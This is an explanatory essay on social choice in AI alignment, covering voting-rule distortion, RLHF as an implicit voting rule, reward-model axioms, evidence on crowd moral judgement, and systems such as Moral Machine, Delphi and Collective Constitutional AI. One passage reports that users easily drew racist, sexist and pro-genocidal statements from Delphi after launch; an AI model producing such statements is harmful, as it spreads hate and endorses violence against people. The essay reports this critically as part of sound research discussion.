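Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the concept of distortion in 2006 to measure such losses. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the total welfare of the best option and that of the option the rule picks. If each person's two values add up to 1, as they do here, the distortion of a majority vote is 3. The ratio approaches 3 when just over half the people vote for A but are nearly indifferent, and everyone else gets nothing from A.

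Total welfare and the welfare of the worst-off person rank the options the same way in this town, but they often don't. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values together, favours the even option by 4 to 3 for each pair made up of one person from each half. If the 3 becomes 3.2, total welfare favours the uneven option by 4.2 to 4 per pair, while Nash welfare and the welfare of the worst-off still favour the even one. The designer has to decide how much inequality a higher total can justify.

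Adding up welfare also requires a common scale. In the town, each person's values sum to 1, which assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Suppose instead that the 51 have fifty times as much at stake as the others, perhaps because they live on the road and the rest only drive along it. Their values become 25.5 for A and 24.5 for B, and A now wins by 1,300.5 to 1,298.5. No one's ranking has changed, so no one can tell from the ballots which scale is right.

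### Elections inside a language model

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, face the same choices when they train a model on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators pick the better of two answers to a question. A second program, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict the annotators' picks. The developer then adjusts the language model towards answers with higher scores while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour.

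The usual scoring formula is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers *x* and *y* have scores *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*), the probability that a person prefers *x* is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))). With equal scores, this is 50%, and if *x* scores 4.6 higher, it is 99%.

Fitting one set of scores for everybody treats disagreement between annotators as random error about a shared truth, as Halpern and colleagues explain. When annotators actually want different things, fitting the scores acts as a voting rule. With unlimited data and a free choice of score for every answer, the fitted scores rank the answers exactly as a Borda count would. Some developers first replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. For the 55 voters and their five principles, this step alone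 would change the winner from D (fewest injuries) to E (protecting the most vulnerable).

In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) want developers to make this choice deliberately. They construct alternative training objectives that correspond to different voting rules, including Copeland's, and work out which conditions each satisfies. A developer could then pick a rule for its properties, but would still need a reason to care about those properties.

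The Borda count also makes the result depend on how many versions of an answer people see. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B. If the developer adds a slightly worse paraphrase of B, 55 people rank the answers A, B, paraphrase, and 45 rank them B, paraphrase, A. B now wins with 145 Borda points, against 110 for A and 45 for the paraphrase. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours, but someone must first specify how to measure whether two answers are close.

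### Distortion in AI training

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked whether training on comparisons at least gives users high average utility. In their model, every answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and users are more likely to pick the answer worth more to them. If two answers differ in worth by *g*, a user picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*βg*)), where *β* is the same for everyone. A distortion of 2 means the best possible model would give users twice the average utility of the trained one.

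This randomness helps because people who hardly care choose almost at random. With *β* at 4.6, someone is 99% likely to choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0. In the town of 100, each of the 51 lukewarm people now picks A only 52% of the time, while the other 49 almost never do. A gets about 27% of the choices and B wins. The comparisons now contain some information about how strongly people feel, which a single deterministic vote from each person did not.

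But they don't reveal enough. Suppose just under 19% of users value a special answer at 1 and all other answers at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With the same *β*, the special answer wins half of its comparisons against every other answer. All the answers look equally good in the data, yet the special one has an average value of about 0.187 and the others about 0.081. When each user supplies only one comparison, no training method can identify the special answer, however many users take part.

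Gölz and colleagues proved that some loss is unavoidable. With one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (*β*/2) × (1 + e^−*β*)/(1 − e^−*β*). For *β* = 4.6 this is about 2.34, so even the best method may deliver only 43% of the achievable average utility.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches that limit. It searches for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. If one answer beats every other, the method chooses it. For the circular preferences of the commuter, the parent and the energy-saver, it would choose each policy a third of the time. RLHF does worse. If training can move the model any distance from its earlier behaviour, RLHF's distortion is at least roughly *β* when *β* is large, and at most the square of the best method's, or about 5.5 in this case. If the model has to stay close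 to its earlier behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with *β*.

The exponential result depends on an awkward combination of circumstances. Annotators rarely compare answers *a* and *b* with each other. They mostly compare either *a* or *b* with a third answer that the original model almost never gives. The reward model fits these frequent comparisons well but ranks *a* and *b* in the wrong order. The trained model can't move far enough from the original to use the third answer, so it has to choose between *a* and *b* using the wrong ranking.

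Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traced the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model gives. They analysed a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be, and found that without the mismatch its distortion grows only in proportion to *β*, as the best method's does. In a plain-language summary of the paper, they describe the resulting model as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". This is stronger than the theorem, which still allows the best possible model to be several times as useful. But the paper removes the main reason for thinking that RLHF fails badly whenever users disagree.

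Both papers measure the average welfare of users, so a person who never uses the model doesn't count, even if its answers affect her. The people who supply comparisons may not represent the users, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labels pooled from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't yield society's preferences. The 2025 model compares welfare between people by giving everyone the same range and the same *β*, so it treats a person who chooses hesitantly as having little at stake, though she may find the question hard. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient, and leave a measure of fairness to later work.

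### When training reverses a unanimous preference

Researchers who don't want to compare welfare between people can test training methods against conditions like Arrow's. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that this suits cases where annotators legitimately differ in their values and there is no common truth to estimate. They use two conditions, the Pareto principle and pairwise majority consistency. The second requires the final ranking to agree with the majority on every pair of options, provided that those majorities form a consistent ranking that the reward model can express.

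They studied reward models that describe each answer by a list of features and score it by a weighted sum of those features. They proved that the standard training method and a wide family of similar methods can violate both conditions. Such a reward model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the reverse.

An invented case shows how. The features are length, in hundreds of words beyond the shortest answer, and politeness.

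| Answer | Extra length | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0 | 0 |
| Blunt | 1 | −1 |
| Long | 10 | 0 |
| Long with thanks | 10 | 0.1 |

Sixty per cent of annotators prefer longer answers and 40% prefer shorter ones. All of them judge by length first and choose the more polite answer when lengths are equal, so they all prefer "long with thanks" to "long". If every annotator compares every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of about 0.047 and politeness about −0.060, so "long with thanks" scores below "long".

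The problem comes from the blunt answer, which is only slightly longer than the brief one but beats it by 60 to 40, the same margin as the long answer. A weighted sum can't attribute that win to such a small difference in length without overstating the appeal of the very long answers, so it attributes the win to rudeness instead. The unanimous preference for thanks has little influence because the two long answers differ by only 0.1. With a separate score for each answer, the method would have put them in the right order.

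Ge and colleagues designed a different rule that satisfies both conditions. They also proved that no rule for this kind of reward model can guarantee the Pareto principle if it uses only which option the majority prefers in each comparison. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that still violates the two conditions, but less often than the standard method does.

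These conditions treat annotators as equals and ignore how strongly they feel. Reversing a preference that every annotator shares is hard to defend in a case like the thank-you, although the people affected may not be among the annotators. Majority consistency is much easier to dispute. In the town of 100, it requires policy A because 51 people prefer it, even though total welfare is much higher under B. A developer who wants a model to be majority-consistent and to have high average utility will sometimes have to choose between the two, and no theorem determines which she should choose.

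### What a stated criterion is good for

A published criterion lets people find out exactly what they disagree about. Gölz and colleagues stated theirs precisely enough for Oko and colleagues to show which circumstances produced the worst losses. Critics can check the proofs if they accept average utility, or dispute that premise if they don't. Developers who only report that their model "reflects human preferences" give critics much less to check or dispute. Baum and Slavkovik worry that training on people's preferences can hide moral choices inside learned models, and stating the criterion makes at least some of those choices visible.

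But total welfare and the Pareto principle are still ethical views chosen in advance. Like the engineer's welfare key, they give only people who accept them a reason to prefer one rule over another.

Theorists do revise criteria that lead to conclusions they dislike. In the older model of distortion, people always vote for whatever they prefer, however slightly. Under that assumption, plurality does best among rules that don't use chance, while the Borda count has infinite distortion. Gölz and colleagues call some of these recommendations unnatural, since social choice theorists widely disregard plurality. Their own assumptions give results that look more sensible, which they count in the assumptions' favour. They are using convictions about good voting rules to assess a method for assessing voting rules, which is a reasonable way to improve a theory but requires someone to supply those convictions.

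## Tests against outcomes that nearly everyone accepts

A utilitarian, a defender of rights and someone with no moral theory can all agree that a famine is a disaster. If crowds reliably avoid such disasters, an advocate of polling could cite that record as a reason to trust them on questions where people disagree, such as how fast a car should pass an asthmatic's house. This test still needs an outside standard, but hardly anyone rejects the one it uses. It also relies on what groups have done, so nobody has to assume how competent they are.

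### Estlund's six disasters

Estlund lists six "primary bads", disasters that are bad on any reasonable moral view: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. Only avoidable cases count, which excludes a war of self-defence and the collapse of a regime whose survival would have been worse.

*Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* sets out Estlund's four requirements for the list. The items must be among the most important matters in politics, varied enough for success on them to be evidence about other matters, few enough to study, and acceptable to people with very different moral views. Because of the last requirement, Estlund leaves out some grave injustices that people argue about.

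Estlund then generalizes from the listed cases to the rest. If democracies avoid the primary bads far more often than chance would, he takes this as evidence that they do better than chance in general, just as scientists gain confidence in a theory's unchecked predictions when some of its other predictions come true. His argument requires only that democracies beat a random choice on a score that gives important decisions more weight, not that they be highly accurate.

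The weighting matters a lot. Suppose a public makes six decisions about disasters, worth ten points each, and 40 ordinary decisions, worth one point each. Flipping a coin would score 50 out of 100 on average. A public that avoids all six disasters but gets only 16 of the ordinary decisions right scores 76. That beats the coin overall, even though the coin would get 20 of the ordinary decisions right on average. An engineer setting speeds for a car makes only ordinary decisions, so the 76 would mislead her.

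Estlund offers the primary bads as a way to investigate how well democracies do, and leaves the investigation to others.

### Democracies and famine

The best-known evidence concerns famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Amartya Sen claimed that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule, and India has had nothing on that scale since it became an independent democracy. China's famine of 1958–61 killed about 30 million people, by a common estimate, under a government that faced neither elections nor a free press.

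Sen's explanation is that newspapers report hunger early and governments fear losing the next election. Famines usually strike a small part of the population, so the threat works only if many voters who have enough to eat will punish a government for letting others starve. That is some evidence of decent judgement in a crowd, but it concerns whole political systems with opposition parties and journalists, which an engineer pooling answers to a questionnaire doesn't have.

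Later writers have questioned Sen's claim. Olivier Rubin, in *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), examined the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people went hungry under elected governments. A defender can reply that far fewer people died than in Bengal, or that some of these democracies barely functioned. Both replies may be fair, but they need evidence other than the hunger itself. If a famine is enough to show that a democracy wasn't functioning, Sen's claim is true by definition and no famine could count against it.

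Sen also supplied the strongest evidence against inferring general competence from the absence of famine. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates, which were about 12 per thousand people in India and 7 per thousand in China. In India's population of 781 million, that difference meant 3.9 million extra deaths a year. India's voters and newspapers had responded to sudden disasters but tolerated everyday deprivation, which killed as many people every eight years or so as China's famine had.

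### Presidents and economic growth

*Testing Epistemic Democracy's Claims for Majority Rule* (Berger and Sales, 2019) uses economic growth as its standard, which is less dramatic than famine but provides far more data.

Their theory's conclusion is weaker than the jury theorem's. They imagine two voters, Alice and Bernice, who disagree about abortion but both want more Americans to have health insurance. Each woman need only be more likely to believe that a candidate would insure more people when this is true than when it is false. Even a voter who would believe it 2% of the time when it is true and 1% when it is false meets this condition. If voters also act on these beliefs and vote independently, being better on insurance raises a candidate's chance of winning, though she may still lose over abortion.

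To see whether voters behave like this, Berger and Sales used the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. They modelled whether each respondent voted for the party that held the presidency, and measured growth as the past year's change in average income after tax and inflation. They adjusted for the respondent's own finances, race, party, state and election year.

In the first model, which covers 21,944 respondents in elections from 1956 to 2016, each extra percentage point of growth raised the odds of a vote for the president's party by about 21%. For someone with a 50% chance of supporting that party, one extra point would raise the chance to about 55%.

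Berger and Sales then added people's beliefs about whether the economy had improved over the past year, which the survey has recorded since 1980. The separate effect of actual growth fell almost to zero. Believing that the economy had improved rather than stayed the same roughly tripled the odds of supporting the president's party. They conclude that growth affects votes by changing what people believe. They also divided respondents by party, race, age, class, education and other characteristics, and found no group whose beliefs ran opposite to the facts.

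To estimate how much this matters, they replaced voters' beliefs in each election with the average belief across all years, as if people knew nothing about their own year. The popular vote would then have gone the other way in 1980, 1992, 2000, 2008 and 2016, which is where their figure of at least five flipped elections comes from. A second method moved beliefs away from the average by a typical amount and changed the popular-vote winner in all ten elections since 1980. Their closing discussion gives a range of three to eight flipped elections. The effect is probably large, but its size depends heavily on what "at random" means. In 2000 and 2016, the winner of the popular vote also did not become president.

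The regressions show that people reward the president's party after a good year for the economy. Williams describes this finding as voters usually choosing the candidate who is better for growth, but the regressions don't estimate how the economy would have done under the challenger. A president may have been lucky with oil prices. Berger and Sales point out that a year of unusually high growth tends to be followed by another. This helps voters forecast the economy, but it doesn't help them judge which candidate would manage it better.

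Their method also leaves out the decisions that people find hardest. They ask what happens when a candidate is better for growth and everything else stays the same, so they can't show whether voters choose well when more growth means dirtier air.

### Groups judging moral dilemmas

Experiments on moral dilemmas come closer to the engineer's question. Many use cases like the footbridge, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice a utilitarian judgement.

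In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2022), Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami had groups of four or five people judge a set of dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. The joint judgements were more utilitarian than the average of the members' private judgements from either before or after the discussion. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* reports that Curşeu and colleagues found a difference in the same direction with ten dilemmas.

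*Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* found the opposite. 119 people judged trolley-type dilemmas first by intuition, then after deliberating, and finally after a group discussion. The share of utilitarian judgements fell from 52.9% to 43.7% and then to 37.0%, and all three pairwise differences were statistically significant. The subtitle describes the setting as "an interdependent culture", which may partly explain the opposite result, though the studies also differ in their dilemmas and procedures.

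These experiments measured how far groups moved towards or away from one moral theory. They had no answer key, so whether a move counts as an improvement depends on whether that theory is right. By the engineer's welfare key, the groups in the first two studies became wiser and those in the third became less wise. The rights key would probably reverse both verdicts. If utilitarian judgement is the mark of wisdom, the title of the adolescent study also implies that groups of teenagers are wiser than groups of adults.

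Knowing why groups shift doesn't settle whether their judgements are better. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that people feel less stress about approving a harmful act when they are in a group. That stress may have kept them from properly weighing the number of lives at stake, in which case the group improved their judgement. Or it may have correctly signalled that pushing a man to his death is wrong, in which case reducing it made their judgement worse. It is also unclear which judgement a designer should collect, since people partly moved away from the group's verdict once they were alone again.

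### Facts as a stand-in for morals

Anyone can check a crowd's answers to general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, by looking up the facts. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) put such questions to 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. People first answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. Averaging the answers of four groups gave a more accurate result than averaging thousands of individual answers.

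Any driving policy likewise depends partly on facts. Residents may misjudge how many minutes a higher speed saves or how far exhaust travels, and this experiment is a good reason to let them talk before asking for estimates. It gives much less reason to trust how much weight they give to harm to a neighbour's lungs, because, as Williams warns, people who agree on the facts can still differ in their values.

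Poor factual judgement is more informative. If a group believes that asthma attacks are never dangerous, its verdict on the road past the house is suspect under both the welfare key and the rights key. The engineer could test groups on the relevant facts and reject the badly informed ones, but two groups that pass may still disagree about the speed.

### Later opinion as the judge

What people later came to think can also substitute for a moral answer key. Gallup has asked Americans since 1958 whether they approve of marriage between Black and white people. Approval rose from 4% that year to 20% in 1968 and 94% in 2021. Hardly anyone would now defend the majority view of 1958, so the later majority view looks like the correct one.

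If today's acceptance of interracial marriage is correct, the polling history counts against crowds. The American public of 1958 was almost unanimous and wrong, and a designer who polled it would have built its error into her machine. The US Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans in 1967, when most people still disapproved of these marriages, so nine judges reached today's answer before the public did. A designer has to use the views people hold now, so it is little help to her if crowds eventually reach the right answer, as an advocate might reply.

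It is also doubtful whether a later crowd is an independent judge. The public of 2021 was better placed in some ways, because it had seen decades of these marriages and could check what their opponents had predicted. But it had also grown up under laws and customs that one side of the dispute had won, and it was still a crowd reporting its own view. The public of 1958 would have judged that view wrong by nearly the same margin, and the dates alone don't show which public was right.

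Opinion also changes direction. Gallup found 42% of Americans in favour of the death penalty for murder in 1966, 80% in 1994 and a little over half in the early 2020s. Someone judging the 1966 public by later opinion would have concluded in 1994 that it was badly wrong, but would have less reason to think so now. The method therefore requires choosing which later public's opinion to use as the standard.

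People choose interracial marriage as the example because they are already sure of the answer. They are sure because they think the state shouldn't forbid two adults to marry over their race, and they would still think so if approval fell to 40% next year. They judge the public of 1958 wrong by this principle, which doesn't depend on either poll.

### Which disasters belong on the list

Disasters seemed to avoid this difficulty because people of any period would condemn them. Williams argues that this agreement is limited. One person might restrict the list of disasters to war, genocide and similar violence, while another might add suicides and drug overdoses, which can kill as many people as an epidemic. People who agree that unjustified wars belong on the list may still disagree about whether the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq were unjustified. If the list is too long, reasonably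 reliable governments will fail the test, and if it is too short, less reliable ones will pass.

A tester could score each government by both a long list and a short one. Williams replies that this starts a regress, because some people will want an even longer list, others will want an even shorter one, and people will raise the same objections to each new pair.

Williams also worries that voters may take care only when disaster threatens. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* raises a similar problem and traces it to Estlund's own requirements. The items are supposed to be varied, but each must be so terrible that every reasonable view condemns it. They therefore all share the feature that makes them easy, which ordinary questions lack. Voters who all dread an epidemic can still disagree about who should pay for hospitals. India's record on famine and everyday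 deprivation fits this objection well.

The same work argues that agreement about avoiding an epidemic doesn't settle how to avoid one, so people might do as well to choose a policy by tossing a coin. This goes too far, because people who disagreed about a policy beforehand can count the deaths afterwards, and a government that keeps doing badly on this measure has failed by a standard its supporters share.

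A more cautious democrat could drop the inference and claim only that democracy is good at avoiding disasters. Williams thinks this democrat gives up too much, because if experts did better on everything else, she would need a strong reason not to prefer them. He adds that she still has to say which disasters count.

Her best reply is that people can agree about some comparisons without agreeing on a list. Suppose three ways of governing a country had produced these disasters over a century (the numbers are invented):

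| | Elected council | Hereditary ruler | Expert board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famines and genocides | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unjustified wars | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Badly handled epidemics | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Waves of overdose deaths | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The council does at least as well as the ruler in every row. Anyone who gives some weight to famines and genocides will prefer the council, however they weight the other outcomes in the table. Nobody has to decide which of those other outcomes count, so the regress doesn't affect this comparison. A critic could still propose a fifth kind of disaster on which the ruler does better, and people would then have to weigh it against the others.

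Williams himself makes a judgement of this kind. Some theorists defend democracy because it lets citizens live as equals. Williams says that if such a democracy became complicit in unjust wars, avoidable famines and genocides, we should question whether it is acceptable. He presumably accepts, then, that disputes about the list do not prevent every verdict.

The council and the expert board are harder to rank, because the order depends on which disasters count. They are tied on the first row alone. Adding wars puts the board ahead, with one disaster to the council's two. Adding epidemics ties them at three each, and adding overdoses puts the council ahead, with six to the board's seven. The engineer has a similar problem. She can reject any method that would produce a car that runs down children to save its passengers a minute, but her crowd and her panel would presumably both pass that test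 and still disagree about the road past the asthmatic resident's house.

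## AI systems built from public views, and how they were measured

Several teams have built AI systems from many people's moral views, and most reported that their systems did well. Some measured how closely the system matched the people whose views went into it. Others asked people whether they liked the output, and one team also ran an existing test written by other researchers.

### A vote over car crashes

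In 2016, researchers put up a website called Moral Machine, where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Each session has 13 dilemmas. In one, the car can kill either a group of pedestrians that includes a female doctor and a cat, or a group of passengers that includes a girl and two elderly people.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) turned these answers, 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors, into a system that could choose for the car. They reasoned that ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles, so a car that needs an answer could get one by combining people's opinions.

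They described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many children die and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. For each visitor they estimated 23 weights, written *β*. The probability that the visitor prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *β* · (*x* − *z*) is how much higher *x* scores than *z*. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 84% if *x* scores 1 higher, and 99.9% if it scores 3 higher. They averaged the weights of all 1.3 million visitors, and the car picks the outcome that scores highest under the averaged weights.

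Averaging people's weights can produce a decision that the majority opposes. Suppose two people's weights favour sparing the passengers by 1 and a third person's favour sparing the pedestrians by 3. The average favours the pedestrians by one third, so the car sacrifices its passengers, even though the passengers could expect 56% of the vote if these three modelled people voted.

Noothigattu and colleagues checked how often this kind of mismatch happens. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged weights picked the same outcome as a Borda count among the modelled visitors 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how well the average reproduces the full vote, which the car can't run because it has only a split second to decide and can't poll a million models in that time.

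The team could not test in the same way whether the modelled visitors resemble the real ones, because nobody knows what those 1.3 million people would choose together in a new dilemma. It estimated 23 weights for each visitor from an average of about 14 comparisons. In simulations with 20 artificial voters who each made 30 comparisons, the method found the right winner 84.3% of the time with ten features and 74.6% of the time with 20. Adding voters improves accuracy, but it does not help with mistakes that most of them share.

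The team also proved that once the engineer has a single averaged model, the voting rule hardly matters. Any rule that treats voters alike and options alike, and never counts added support against an option, will accept the car's choice. But no model of this kind could have produced the 55 ballots that gave her five winners, because it assumes that people's views are scattered around one shared view, which these 55 people don't have.

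None of these tests involves a right answer. The team quoted Conitzer and colleagues' hope that pooling views cancels out individual moral mistakes, but a test of whether an average matches a vote can't show that it does. The team called the system's decisions "credible", and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that they never directly equate a credible decision with an ethical one. They also asked whether gender and profession should have any effect on who lives. The averaged weights can't settle that question, because someone had already chosen to include gender as a factor before the weights were calculated.

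Members of the team later used the method with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. They asked a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees which organisations should receive donated food. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models built from their answers predicted individual choices with about 90% accuracy. This is a better test of fidelity because it uses real people's answers, but it still can't show whether the food went to the right organisations.

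### Delphi and its crowdworkers

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online. Anyone could type in a situation and get a moral verdict. Delphi's verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes the system's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which the builders compiled from existing datasets. It contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The builders left the judgements unchanged.

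According to a Carnegie Council article, visitors found it easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements out of Delphi after its launch, and within days the site carried a disclaimer. Soon afterwards, users had to accept terms and conditions before asking anything. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as acceptable, but not $15 billion.

In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, published more than three years later, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time on examples it had not seen in training. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched them 79.5% of the time. These scores measure agreement with the crowdworkers, who were mainly educated, white and American, and don't show which system is more ethical. Delphi was trained on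 1.7 million judgements from that group, so it should predict their labels better than a model without that training.

Many of the test cases also seem to be easy. Delphi scored 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the examples, and one of the source datasets consists of deliberately unambiguous situations. A high score on easy cases may be a poor predictor of the score on hard ones, as with the 70 driving cases on which both answer keys agreed.

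Jiang and colleagues are frank about Delphi's failures, which can be of two kinds. When Delphi approved of genocide, it presumably gave an answer that its crowdworkers would have rejected, so it failed to match them. Jiang and colleagues also warn that a model like this can pick up prejudices that crowdworkers share. Such a model matches its labels, so anyone who calls it biased has to use a standard that the labellers didn't supply.

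Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reported that Delphi's builders tested it against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a standard that didn't come from crowdworkers. In their journal article, the builders also argue for adding top-down constraints to correct for shared bias. They had chosen the bottom-up approach partly to reduce the role of their own moral judgement, and they concede that they couldn't remove it entirely.

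### Guessing the weight of an ox

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, think that no accuracy score could make a system like Delphi safe. They recall the contest in which fairgoers guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the truth. An ox has one weight, which anyone can check with scales, and Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. A model trained on judgements from those places could inherit the prejudice and present it as the correct answer.

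Delphi's builders said that it only describes what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that any system that outputs "it's wrong" is telling people what to do, whatever its builders intended. They have a point, because Delphi outputs "it's wrong" rather than "most of our labellers would call this wrong", which is a report that anyone can check.

The builders counted the variety of views in their data as a strength. It is one for a survey, because people do disagree. But when two judgements conflict, a machine that gives a single verdict has to drop one or blend them, and the builders' accuracy score gives no reason to prefer either method.

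Talat and colleagues also object that Delphi leaves out the argument through which ethics develops, and they call the result "populism without democracy". People who opposed slavery were once a minority, and they changed the majority's mind by disagreeing with it. Averaging everyone's views at one moment would have meant treating theirs as noise. A person who objects to Delphi's verdict also has nobody to argue with.

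This is a strong case against Delphi, but it is less clear what should replace Delphi. Talat and colleagues say that morality has no single verifiable answer, and also that discrimination against Roma people is unethical even where most people support it. They can hold both views if they offer the second as their own contribution to the debate. Like everyone else in this dispute, they are then relying on a standard that their opponents may reject. Debate does not guarantee moral improvement either, since a town can argue for a month and end up treating its neighbours worse.

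### Asking people whether they approve

A builder who doesn't want to rely on old labels can show people the finished output and ask what they think of it.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

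More than 5,000 people in Britain took part across the experiments. Group members preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, a modest preference, since two equally good mediators would split the votes evenly. Outside raters also scored the machine's statements higher for clarity and fairness, and group members' positions tended to move closer together. These results are useful for anyone who wants a group to find wording its members can accept.

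But five residents could agree on a statement that supports routing through traffic past the next village, and every measure in the experiment could come out well even though nobody from that village was in the group. The system also doesn't check facts, so the five could be agreeing on something false.

The moral graph, described in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), is more ambitious because participants judge wisdom directly. A chatbot interviews each participant about what to pay attention to in a difficult case, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, and turns each answer into a short description of a value. Participants then read about someone who moves from one value to another and say whether that person became wiser. Their answers link the values into a network, and the values that participants most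 often see as wiser rank highest.

This differs from a vote count because a value that few people start with can still win. Suppose ten people start with the value "tell her the rules" and three with "help her think about who she can trust". If eight of the ten agree that moving to the second value would be wiser, it wins, although only three people started with it. The authors report that values held by people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest without anybody naming those people as experts. In a sample of 500 Americans, 89% felt that the process represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair.

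A minority can therefore win, which is an improvement on a plain poll for anyone who worries that good ideas start out unpopular. But the participants decide what is wiser, and the evidence that the process worked is their own opinion of whether it was fair. If they share a blind spot, they will see a move towards it as growth. The graph will persuade someone who already thinks that people recognise wisdom when they meet it, but the 89% gives a doubter no reason to change her mind.

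Other researchers have asked the public to compare a machine's moral advice with an expert's. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues took dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. About 900 Americans rated the advice of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

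The word "perceived" in the title is accurate, because the public rated the answers, but it is easy to forget. Judging moral expertise by those ratings is like letting the crowd mark the panel's answers in the invented contest between them. Using GPT-4o adds another problem. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so high ratings from the public partly confirm that the training worked. The philosopher had no such training, and a columnist may sometimes want to tell readers what they would rather not hear.

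Approval can be good evidence that people would accept a system, that they felt heard, or that a statement expresses what they meant. These things matter a great deal to anyone who wants people to have a say, since a process that left most of them feeling cheated would be hard to defend on that ground. But the argument becomes circular when a builder offers approval as proof that the ethics is better. The builder claims that combining people's views gives a good result, then supports the claim by showing that people's combined view of the result is favourable. This relies on a second poll without giving a reason to trust it.

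### A bias test that the public didn't write

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the comparison that Seth Baum left untested. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them partly with a written list of principles called a constitution. A model criticises and revises its own answers using the list. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements that had support across different groups of opinion into a public constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's by about half.

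They then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions, including age, race, religion and disability.

The bias figure comes from a benchmark called BBQ, which other researchers published in 2022. A typical item describes an old man and a young man outside a shop and asks which one had trouble with his phone. The description doesn't include that information, so the correct answer is that one can't tell. A model that keeps picking the old man gets a worse score.

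This test avoids circularity by judging the model against a predetermined ethical view that nobody should assume things about a stranger because of his age or race. The people who voted on principles had no part in writing the answer key, and their constitution could have failed. If the 1,000 Americans had voted for a principle that told the model to trust stereotypes, the model would have scored worse on BBQ, and the researchers would have reported a defect in the public's constitution rather than concluding that the benchmark was out of touch.

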